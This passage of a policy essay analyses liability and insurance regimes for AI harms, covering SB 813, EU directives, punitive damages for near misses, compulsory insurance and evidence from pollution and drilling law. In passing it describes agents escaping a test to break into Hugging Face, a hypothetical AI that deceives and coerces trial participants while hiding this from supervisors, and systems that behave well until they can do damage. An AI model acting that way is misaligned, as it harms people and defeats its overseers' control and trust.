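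Senators then weakened the protection. By May 2025, certification only created a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 drops that presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

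*California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, describes the phrase as unclear but suggests that a court might count an audit in a company's favour. An audit could also count against the company. If the auditors had warned that an agent could escape and the company had ignored them, the victim's lawyer could use their report as evidence. Under strict liability, an audit would matter much less.

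SB 813 creates official standards for organizations that assess AI risks, but it does not require anyone to have an audit. Aguirre's scheme would need such organizations to approve safety cases. GovBuddy's text lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. That prevents the crudest form of corruption, but auditors could still lose clients for being strict.

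### The European Union's choice

The European Union considered two directives on AI and liability and adopted one. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed the milder AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after governments and legislators failed to agree on it.

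The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they can't exclude their liability to victims by contract.

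Victims also get help with proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. This resembles the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm.

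The directive would still not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. It suits a person injured by a faulty household robot far better than a company attacked by someone else's agents. It also lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. AI developers will probably try to use this defence, because they often cannot predict what their models will do.

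## Can liability deter harms too large to pay for?

The prospect of paying damages makes a company more careful only if it expects its victims to sue and win. The company also needs enough money to pay them, because it cannot lose more than it has, and some way to reduce the danger, such as testing its product for longer. A blasting company that might crack a neighbour's foundation usually meets all three conditions, but an AI company that might cause a catastrophe may meet none of them.

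### Whether anybody could sue and win

Nobody can sue after human extinction, a problem that AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from April 2024, discusses at length. Weil's example is a company considering a release that has a 50% chance of making it $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that amounts to $80 billion. The expected harm exceeds the company's expected gain, but no court could collect damages from the company if the world were destroyed.

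Smaller disasters can also leave victims without a remedy. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) points out that a foreign developer may have no assets in the country where it does the damage, and that the law shields many governments from lawsuits. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would have little influence on them, because officials respond more to politics than to damages.

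Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win in court because they don't have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the accident. In a negligence case against a developer that skipped a month of testing, for example, the claimant has to show that the extra month would have prevented the accident, which is hard when nobody can trace the model's reasoning. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

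A company may also find it hard to reduce the danger. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) concedes that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Liability can then work only by persuading a company to wait, perhaps six months, for better safety tools. Leaders who do not believe in the danger will see no reason to wait.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

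Even if victims sue and win, the company may be judgment-proof, meaning it owns less than it could owe. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives such a company less reason to be careful than negligence does. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million.

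Under strict liability, the company loses everything if the disaster happens, but it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Its expected loss is therefore the chance of disaster multiplied by $5 billion. The last column of the table uses the full $200 billion instead.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Company's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
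| nothing | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The company buys the $10 million programme, although the $200 million one would be much better for everyone else. It will not spend another $40 million to save itself an expected $25 million.

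A richer company has more to lose and so chooses differently. If its assets are A, in millions of dollars, it is indifferent between the two cheaper programmes when

10 + 0.01A = 50 + 0.005A

which gives A = 8,000, or $8 billion. Above that, it prefers the $50 million programme. It is indifferent between the two dearer ones when

50 + 0.005A = 200 + 0.001A

which gives $37.5 billion. Above that level, strict liability leads the company to buy the best protection, even though it still could not pay for the whole disaster.

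### Whether negligence does better

Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so care can save it from bankruptcy. Suppose courts require the $50 million programme. The $5 billion company can comply for $50 million or keep the cheapest programme at a total cost of $60 million. It complies, which leaves half the risk that would remain under strict liability.

If courts require the $200 million programme, the company will not comply, because the cheapest programme would cost it only $60 million in total, even if it were certain to lose in court. The incentive to adopt the most expensive programme is therefore far too weak, although Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this company "a significant rational incentive" to adopt both of the more expensive ones. The company would need more than $30 billion in assets before it complied, which is not much below the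 $37.5 billion it would need under strict liability.

How well negligence deters also depends on what the jury decides after the disaster. Suppose courts require the $50 million programme and the $5 billion company buys it, but a jury might still find the company careless. Its total cost is $50 million plus up to $25 million, depending on how likely it is to lose. This is cheaper than the $60 million alternative only if its chance of winning is above 60%. After a $200 billion disaster, its chance would probably be lower than that. Ramakrishnan describes the chance of escaping liability as small under his malfunction rule, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour.

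His argument is stronger when a developer can limit the size of a disaster without changing its probability. He describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the larger profit. Under negligence, the safer release might help persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. If the developer is worth $500 billion and the safer release raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, that advantage is worth $1 billion to it on average, given the 1% risk of disaster.

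Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence. A general counsel can tell the chief executive that following the industry's best practices may one day save the company. Under strict liability, the general counsel can't make that argument, and programmers and salespeople may make more of the decisions.

### What the figures imply for the largest companies

On Ramakrishnan's figures, strict liability is the safer choice for the leading AI companies, which are worth far more than $37.5 billion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), OpenAI was seeking new investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company of that size would buy the $200 million programme under strict liability, but under negligence it would do so only if courts required it. If courts were satisfied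 with the $50 million programme, even the richest company would have no legal reason to do more.

The problem returns if the possible damage is larger, say $10 trillion. If a further $2 billion of safety work would lower the probability of the disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would save society $9 billion on average. But a company worth $1.4 trillion can lose no more than that, so the work would save the company only $1.26 billion on average. That is less than the work costs, so the company would not do it.

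A high valuation also does more to deter the company than to compensate victims. Shareholders stand to lose the whole $1.4 trillion, so they have a strong reason to avoid disaster. But victims can collect only what the company is worth afterwards, when its customers may have left and its best product may be off the market.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe, when their systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A court would award ordinary compensation for the accident and add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

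Suppose releasing a model creates a 0.1% risk of $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a court could never collect $10 trillion. If the release also has a 50% chance of causing a near miss, the court could award $20 billion when one occurs. The company would then expect to pay $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the company probably could not pay either. This remedy therefore works only when a near miss is fairly likely.

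Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

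The $2 billion award in this example is high enough only if the accident in the trial was certain to happen. If that accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the right award would be $20 billion.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can correct this. A claimant's punitive damages are

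S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to pay for. CP is the claimant's ordinary damages, and CT is the total payable harm that the company should have expected. In the clinical trial with a 10% chance of an accident, CT is $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million in harm that the accident actually causes. Each participant gets a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, so the hundred participants together get $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the mistake back.

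The last fraction measures how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this kind of accident also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the payable harm the system might do. Punitive damages would therefore be large for a system that lies to its supervisors and almost none for one that makes arithmetic mistakes in invoices.

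The break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural case for such damages, because agents that escape from a test could do far more harm than these did. Aguirre's proposal would make OpenAI pay for the harm the break-in caused, but not for the greater harm it risked.

### Objections to near-miss damages

American law allows punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which most victims of AI accidents could not prove. Courts also limit the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages, because the Constitution guarantees due process. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but replies that some precedents allow high ratios, that state courts or legislators could drop the requirement of recklessness, and that the change fits one of the main purposes of punitive damages, deterring conduct that compensation alone would not. But a state cannot waive a limit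 in the federal Constitution, so a company could appeal a 200 to 1 award even if a statute authorized it.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the idea would work even if it were legal. Juries would have little basis for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so their awards would vary widely. A company might then find it cheaper to hire excellent lawyers than to make its system safer.

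Weil replies that every attempt to reduce AI risk, including licences and safety subsidies, relies on some estimate of the risk's size. Unlike a regulator deciding beforehand, a jury at least knows how the system failed. In the AXRP interview, he adds that liability can still deter harm when juries make large mistakes, as long as they are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay.

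Unpredictable juries make liability too weak a deterrent for any company that the larger awards would bankrupt, even if awards are correct on average. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but half of all juries award nothing and the other half award $40 billion. A company with $25 billion would pay nothing in half the cases and $25 billion in the rest, an average of only $12.5 billion.

In its reply to Frazier, the Institute for Law & AI defends liability by arguing that it does not require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, because a court waits until someone is injured. This is true of ordinary damages but much less true of near-miss damages, because the jury has to quantify a catastrophe that never happened.

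Companies might also respond by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train its agents never to deceive people in clinical trials without removing their tendency to deceive. It would then pay for fewer near misses, but the first serious deception might come in a far more dangerous setting. Weil's formula is meant to discourage this. If a company reduces the harms it can pay for but not the risk of catastrophe, it saves on ordinary damages, but the punitive damages it should expect stay the same, because the same total is spread over fewer victims. Weil notes an exception for companies that eliminate the smaller accidents altogether. This exception is large, because a company facing a $20 billion award has a strong incentive to eliminate them.

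Weil accepts that his plan fails if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. But an AI system that understood its situation might behave well until it could do serious damage, and so give few warnings. His plan seems more promising for hacking, where agents have already caused smaller accidents.

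His plan would also make some victims very rich. A participant who suffered $100,000 of harm would receive more than $20 million, mostly for a disaster that never affected him. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which seems a better use of the money.

### Compulsory insurance

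A legislature could instead require developers to insure themselves against large accidents. In an AXRP interview, Weil describes how this might work alongside licences. A regulator would estimate the worst damage a system could do, and the developer could release the system only if it bought that much cover. Weil likes this because insurers are more cautious than AI companies. Even if a developer's leaders thought the danger was imaginary, they would have to convince an insurer that would lose money if they were wrong.

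Insurance would change the choice in Ramakrishnan's example. Suppose the $5 billion company has to buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer sets a premium equal to the expected claim. With the $10 million safety programme, the chance of disaster is 1%, so the premium is $200 million. With the $50 million programme, the premium falls to $100 million. The company spends an extra $40 million on safety and saves $100 million on its premium, so it buys the better programme. It would still not buy the $200 million programme, which costs $150 million more but saves only $80 million in premiums and $20 million in its own expected losses.

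This works only if the insurer knows which programme the company has bought. If it charges everyone the same premium, the company has no reason to spend more than $10 million. Insurance can also make policyholders more careless, because someone else pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each claim and refusing to cover careless customers.

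Trout (2025) also estimates, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, spread over several policies. That would pay for a tenth of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to spare, so they could not pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute also says that a single failure of frontier AI could do more damage than any insurer can absorb.

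In mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion without insurance, that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise money from investors, and that small companies such as Mistral and Cohere could not pay. His figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports a run rate more than thirty times higher. The companies that could not pay for a $20 billion accident are now mostly the smaller ones.

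Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that insurers could do less about judgment-proof developers than about overconfident founders and safety research that no company wants to pay for alone, because its competitors would benefit too. He therefore suggests requiring a few large developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes. Ideally, they would own a specialized insurer together, so that each had a reason to watch the others. He would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it owns alone, since it would then be vouching for itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling such insurance, although he says the company did not fund the research.

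### How insurers have responded to AI

Many existing policies do not mention AI, so they may cover accidents that the insurer never considered when it set the premium. Trout thinks most small AI accidents were probably insured in 2025 for this reason. But insurers had begun to add AI exclusions to their policies. In November 2025, the trade publication Independent Agent reported that Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, would introduce exclusions for generative AI.

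Large accidents were already mostly uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable for harms that include disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer could owe damages that its insurer refuses to pay. Policies also limit the payment for a single mistake. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

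Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a standard list of conditions for insurable risks. Losses should happen at random, the largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and customer. Losses from an AI catastrophe have no obvious upper limit, and a criminal who misuses a model does not act at random. Copies of one model could also fail in thousands of companies on the same day, so an insurer could not rely on premiums from unaffected customers to pay the claims.

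If legislators required cover that nobody would sell, the requirement would work as a ban. Weil accepts this, saying that a developer that cannot persuade an insurer, or find investors to put up the money instead, should not release its system. Aguirre would probably agree, but such a ban would depend on conditions in the insurance market. When insurers competed hard for customers, they might cover a dangerous system too cheaply. Trout notes that insurers in other fields have underpriced cover to win business.

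### The state as last insurer

A government could cover the losses that private insurers will not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a structure like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for American nuclear power. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after a nuclear accident, the industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In return for similar help, AI developers might have to meet security standards and pay the government a premium.

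Weil opposes this model for AI because it limits how much the companies themselves can lose. He thinks it makes sense if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, but he wants liability to deter developers from taking catastrophic risks, and it would deter them less if taxpayers covered the largest losses. He also says that governments know how to make nuclear plants safe but not how to make AI safe.

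Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is more favourable to the nuclear model. He argues that compulsory insurance would reward companies for studying the risks and developing safer designs, though it could not replace regulation. For disasters that private insurers cannot cover, he proposes that the state charge developers a fee that rises with the danger. Trout says governments cannot credibly promise to leave the victims of a huge disaster without help, so in practice they already insure AI companies for free.

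Under Trout's plan, any developer above a compute threshold would pay a fee for each training run. If a run carried a 0.1% risk of $10 trillion in damage, a fee covering the full expected damage would be $10 billion. The government would collect the fee in advance, so it would not have to wait for an accident and hope the company could still pay. Near-miss damages could also make a company pay for a risk of extinction, but only after a smaller accident. Trout admits that no government could compensate anyone after an extinction, but the fee would still discourage the risk, much as a tax on pollution discourages pollution.

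To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the risk above 1%, and the group had predicted only 15% would, those experts earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly themselves.

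A developer would still want to report a low risk to reduce its fee, so Trout would leave that developer's answers out when calculating the fee. He would also use the money to support safety research, adding more to projects that several companies had paid into. Under the usual matching formula, four contributions of $1 million each would give a project $16 million in total, while a single contribution of $4 million would not be matched.

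Experts could answer the survey honestly and still be wrong. If their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred, the resulting fees would range from $100 million to $10 billion, and rewarding honesty would not reveal which is correct. Trout acknowledges that both the survey and the funding formula need more testing. A modest fee would be easier to defend than a full one, and it would still make dangerous training runs more expensive than safe ones.

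### What executives have to lose

When a company cannot pay, a court could make its executives pay as well. Even a billionaire could not cover much of a $200 billion disaster, so this would hardly help the victims. But personal liability can make executives more careful even when the company has nothing left to lose.

Personal liability would affect some executives more than others. Suppose a founder owns $1.9 billion of the company's shares and has $100 million elsewhere. Bankruptcy would wipe out the shares anyway, so personal liability puts only the remaining 5% of his wealth at risk. A hired manager with few shares and $10 million in savings could lose everything, so he has much more reason to object to a dangerous release. Criminal penalties, which Aguirre proposes for the worst cases, would worry both, because a prison sentence does not depend on wealth.

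Personal liability would be most useful after a disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may "gamble for resurrection" while the case goes through the courts. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to owe $60 billion in three years. If it carries on as usual, its shareholders will get nothing. If it rushes out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion, they have the same chance of keeping $90 billion. The new model might also cause a second catastrophe, but that would cost the shareholders nothing more. An executive whose own savings were at risk might refuse the gamble.

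Ramakrishnan suggests tying personal liability to particular failures. Officers and directors would have to pay if their company caused a catastrophe and had not hired competent independent experts to look for such dangers. The same might apply if the company had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that could plausibly have prevented the disaster. Executives would then know what they have to do to protect themselves, whereas making them pay regardless of the precautions they took would mostly discourage cautious people from taking the job.

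### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can also make a company reluctant to look for danger. If a developer tests a model and finds that it helps people make weapons, its test results may later help a victim's lawyer prove that the model caused an attack. They also show that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for AI, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology and society depends on them to discover its risks. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can order tests in those industries.

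Strict liability removes part of the problem, since a victim can be compensated without proving carelessness. But what the company knew would still affect punitive damages. Evidence of causation would also become more damaging to the company, because causation might be all the victim still had to prove.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a powerful model. If customers use it on the developer's own servers, the developer's records may show who used it for an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Fear of liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish, even though publishing is more dangerous. Negligence, unlike strict liability, also gives it a reason to hesitate, because a jury might find publication careless.

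His argument applies to some kinds of testing more than others. A company that expects to pay for an accident has good reason to look for flaws that it can fix before release. If a $1 million test has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $100 million of damage, the test saves the company $9 million on average. The company has less reason to investigate harm that has already happened, or to study a danger that it does not know how to fix. Most research on whether AI systems might escape human control is about dangers of this last kind.

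Near-miss damages would make this worse. Weil suggests having juries estimate the risk of catastrophe from tests of whether a model deceives people, seeks power or resists shutdown. These are the tests that safety researchers most want companies to run, and under his plan a bad result could add billions to an award.

Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for companies that do not look for harm, report it, or employ independent investigators. Kierans and colleagues would require developers to document their safety work. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let courts draw conclusions against a company that had not kept its records. These measures would help after ordinary accidents, because silence would no longer be the cheaper choice. But courts can punish a company more easily for a missing record than for a question its researchers never asked, and insurers might not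 ask it either. Trout reports that critics have found insurers encouraging their customers to hide information and fill in checklists to avoid liability.

Extra damages also have no effect on a company that the original damages would already bankrupt. Ramakrishnan therefore does not expect any change in liability law to be enough. He wants regulators, or independent experts with legal powers, to make sure developers investigate the dangers before anyone is hurt.

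## What strict liability has done in other dangerous industries

Chemical companies, oil drillers and nuclear operators have faced liability for dangerous work for decades, and economists have studied how some of them respond. Most of the studies described here count spills, leaks and broken rules, which happen often enough for researchers to compare the numbers before and after a change in the law. None includes a harm on the scale of the disasters Aguirre fears, so the studies are much better evidence about ordinary accidents with AI agents than about catastrophes.

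### Toxic waste under state law

American states have their own versions of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites. Some states made polluters strictly liable and others did not, and they changed their rules in different years. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) used these differences to test whether strict liability prevents accidental releases of pollution, and found that it made them rarer and less severe.

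Comparing states with and without strict liability can mislead, because a state may adopt strict liability in response to frequent spills, which would make the law seem to cause them. In the 2001 version, Austin and Alberini reported that strict liability reduced releases when their statistical model also explained why states had adopted it, so the result depends on how good that explanation is. Alberini and Austin's *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* suggests several possible reasons. Some states may have wanted rich companies to pay for the clean-up, while others may have lacked money for environmental problems or worried about discouraging business. A state that lacks money may also inspect its factories less often, which could lead to more spills under any liability rule. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Austin and Alberini, 1998) reported varied results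 for spills of selected chemicals.

This is the only research described here that tests strict liability itself, and it gives Aguirre moderate support. But chemical companies knew how to prevent most spills, for instance by maintaining their tanks and training their staff, and they could estimate the cost of future spills from past ones. AI developers have almost no accident history, so there is little data to persuade an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary.

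Alberini and Austin also found that in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. They suggest that these firms, which had less to lose, may have specialized in riskier work. They add that the law had not necessarily increased the number of small firms.

### Moving danger into companies with few assets

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to appear, such as diseases that workers develop long after exposure to a harmful substance. A large company can hand the dangerous part of its production to a small separate firm, which may have closed or have little money left by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

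Small firms enter an industry for many reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive. The long delay also gives a company decades to rearrange its affairs, whereas an AI agent might do its damage within hours of release. A developer could still set up a thinly funded company before the release, but under Aguirre's Appendix C the developer would remain liable as the system's creator.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) provides the best evidence on this kind of avoidance. A parent company, like any other shareholder, normally loses only what it invested in a subsidiary. Cleaning up a site under the federal Superfund law costs $43 million on average, and if the subsidiary responsible for the pollution goes bankrupt, the government would like the parent to pay.

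Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the Superfund law could make a parent company pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In some regions it was enough that the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected both tests. A parent now has to pay only if it ran the polluting facility itself, or if it abused the legal separation between the companies, for example to commit fraud. The ruling gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little elsewhere.

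Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using pollution reports that companies must send to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They could compare plants in one area with plants in the other that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. The plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, but did not produce more or hire more workers. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Plants without a parent company showed no increase,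 which makes it less likely that something else in those regions caused the change.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. Nearly 85% of the entries for individual chemicals record no ground pollution, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. Estimates made this way can depend on the units, although they say that adding 1,000 pounds instead made no material difference.

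The leading AI companies are rich, but so were many of these parent companies. A high valuation can deter a dangerous release only if the company that owes the damages has the money. Legislators should therefore decide when a parent pays for its subsidiary's AI system. The ARCH Act's test of day-to-day managerial authority resembles a test that the Supreme Court rejected for Superfund. Appendix C has no specific rule for parents.

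Akey and Appel also found that the extra pollution came from companies whose executives gained most from a volatile share price. This gives some support to Aguirre's plan to make executives personally liable, since AI companies also pay their leaders largely in shares.

### Texas drillers and compulsory bonds

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, because an unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A small operator can avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan" well.

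In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to show that somebody would pay. Most would do this with a bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the operator does not. Under *Tex. Nat. Resources Code Section 91.104* (Public.Law), Texas also accepts letters of credit, cash deposits and certain insurance policies. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers base their prices on an operator's finances and safety record, so a careless company with little money would pay more.

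The rule took effect in March 2002, and each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state, not the operator, chose the renewal month, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the production of operators that already had bonds with that of operators that did not yet need them. The table shows his estimates of the share of operators that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

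| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Operators leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower also found that violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, and that blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) fell by about 69% per active drilling rig. The smallest 80% of operators reduced their production by about 5%, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

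The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so he had to use statewide totals, which cannot show whether the small operators improved. Using Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a 51% fall. He also checked the other rules Texas introduced at the time and found that they were mostly procedural and unlikely to explain so large a drop.

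This is good evidence that liability works better when companies cannot escape it through bankruptcy. It also suggests that compulsory insurance for AI would have the most effect on companies that could not otherwise pay for the harm they cause. The largest drillers, which could already pay for their accidents, hardly changed their behaviour. The leading AI developers would probably react the same way to a bond for a few billion dollars. Like the small drillers, they would be unable to pay for a large enough disaster, such as one that caused $10 trillion in damage, but nobody could sell them a bond that large.

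Insurers would also find it harder to set premiums for AI developers. Boomhower counted 8,235 producing operators in the six years before the rule, and insurers could look up their past violations. An insurer of frontier AI would have a handful of customers and very few accidents to learn from. If it charged more to protect itself, some safe small developers might have to close. That would leave more of the industry to a few large companies, an outcome Aguirre wants to avoid.

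Bonds did not permanently solve Texas's orphan well problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* puts the number above 12,000 in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. Operators can still abandon wells if the bond is smaller than the cost of plugging them. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes companies that see little reason to plug wells just to recover "tiny bonds," so they go bankrupt instead.

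Larger companies can also sell their old wells before they have to pay to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little money were especially likely to be sold, and tended to go to companies with lower revenues. They followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not been sold. Some of these sales made economic sense, because a small operator with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer.

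An AI developer might similarly sell an old model to a small company that runs it cheaply and has no assets to lose. Appendix C would discourage this because the developer would remain liable together with the company hosting the model. Texas would have fewer orphan wells if the original driller always had to pay for plugging when later owners could not.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

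Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examined, because an accident in either could cost more than the industry can pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to arrange compensation in advance and limit what operators could owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the limit helped encourage private investment.

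The money comes in two layers. Large plants carry $500 million of private insurance, which the American Nuclear Society says rose from $450 million at the start of 2024. If an accident costs more, all US reactor owners share the rest, up to a limit. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* puts that limit at $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a possible surcharge. For the 95 reactors in the 2025 edition, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for all the money.

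The industry owes nothing beyond these two layers. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The Act also channels claims to the operator's insurance. If a supplier's faulty valve caused a release of radiation, victims could still sue the supplier, but the operator's cover would pay the damages. Victims therefore know whose insurance will pay, and suppliers do not each need to buy their own nuclear cover. Appendix C takes the opposite approach with its joint and several liability. In the most serious accidents, operators must also give up several legal defences, which makes their liability under the Act close to strict.

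Researchers can't easily tell whether Price-Anderson has made nuclear plants safer, because it applies to every commercial reactor in the country and they have no similar plants outside the scheme to compare. Operators also need a federal licence and undergo regular inspections, which probably affect safety more. The most serious American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

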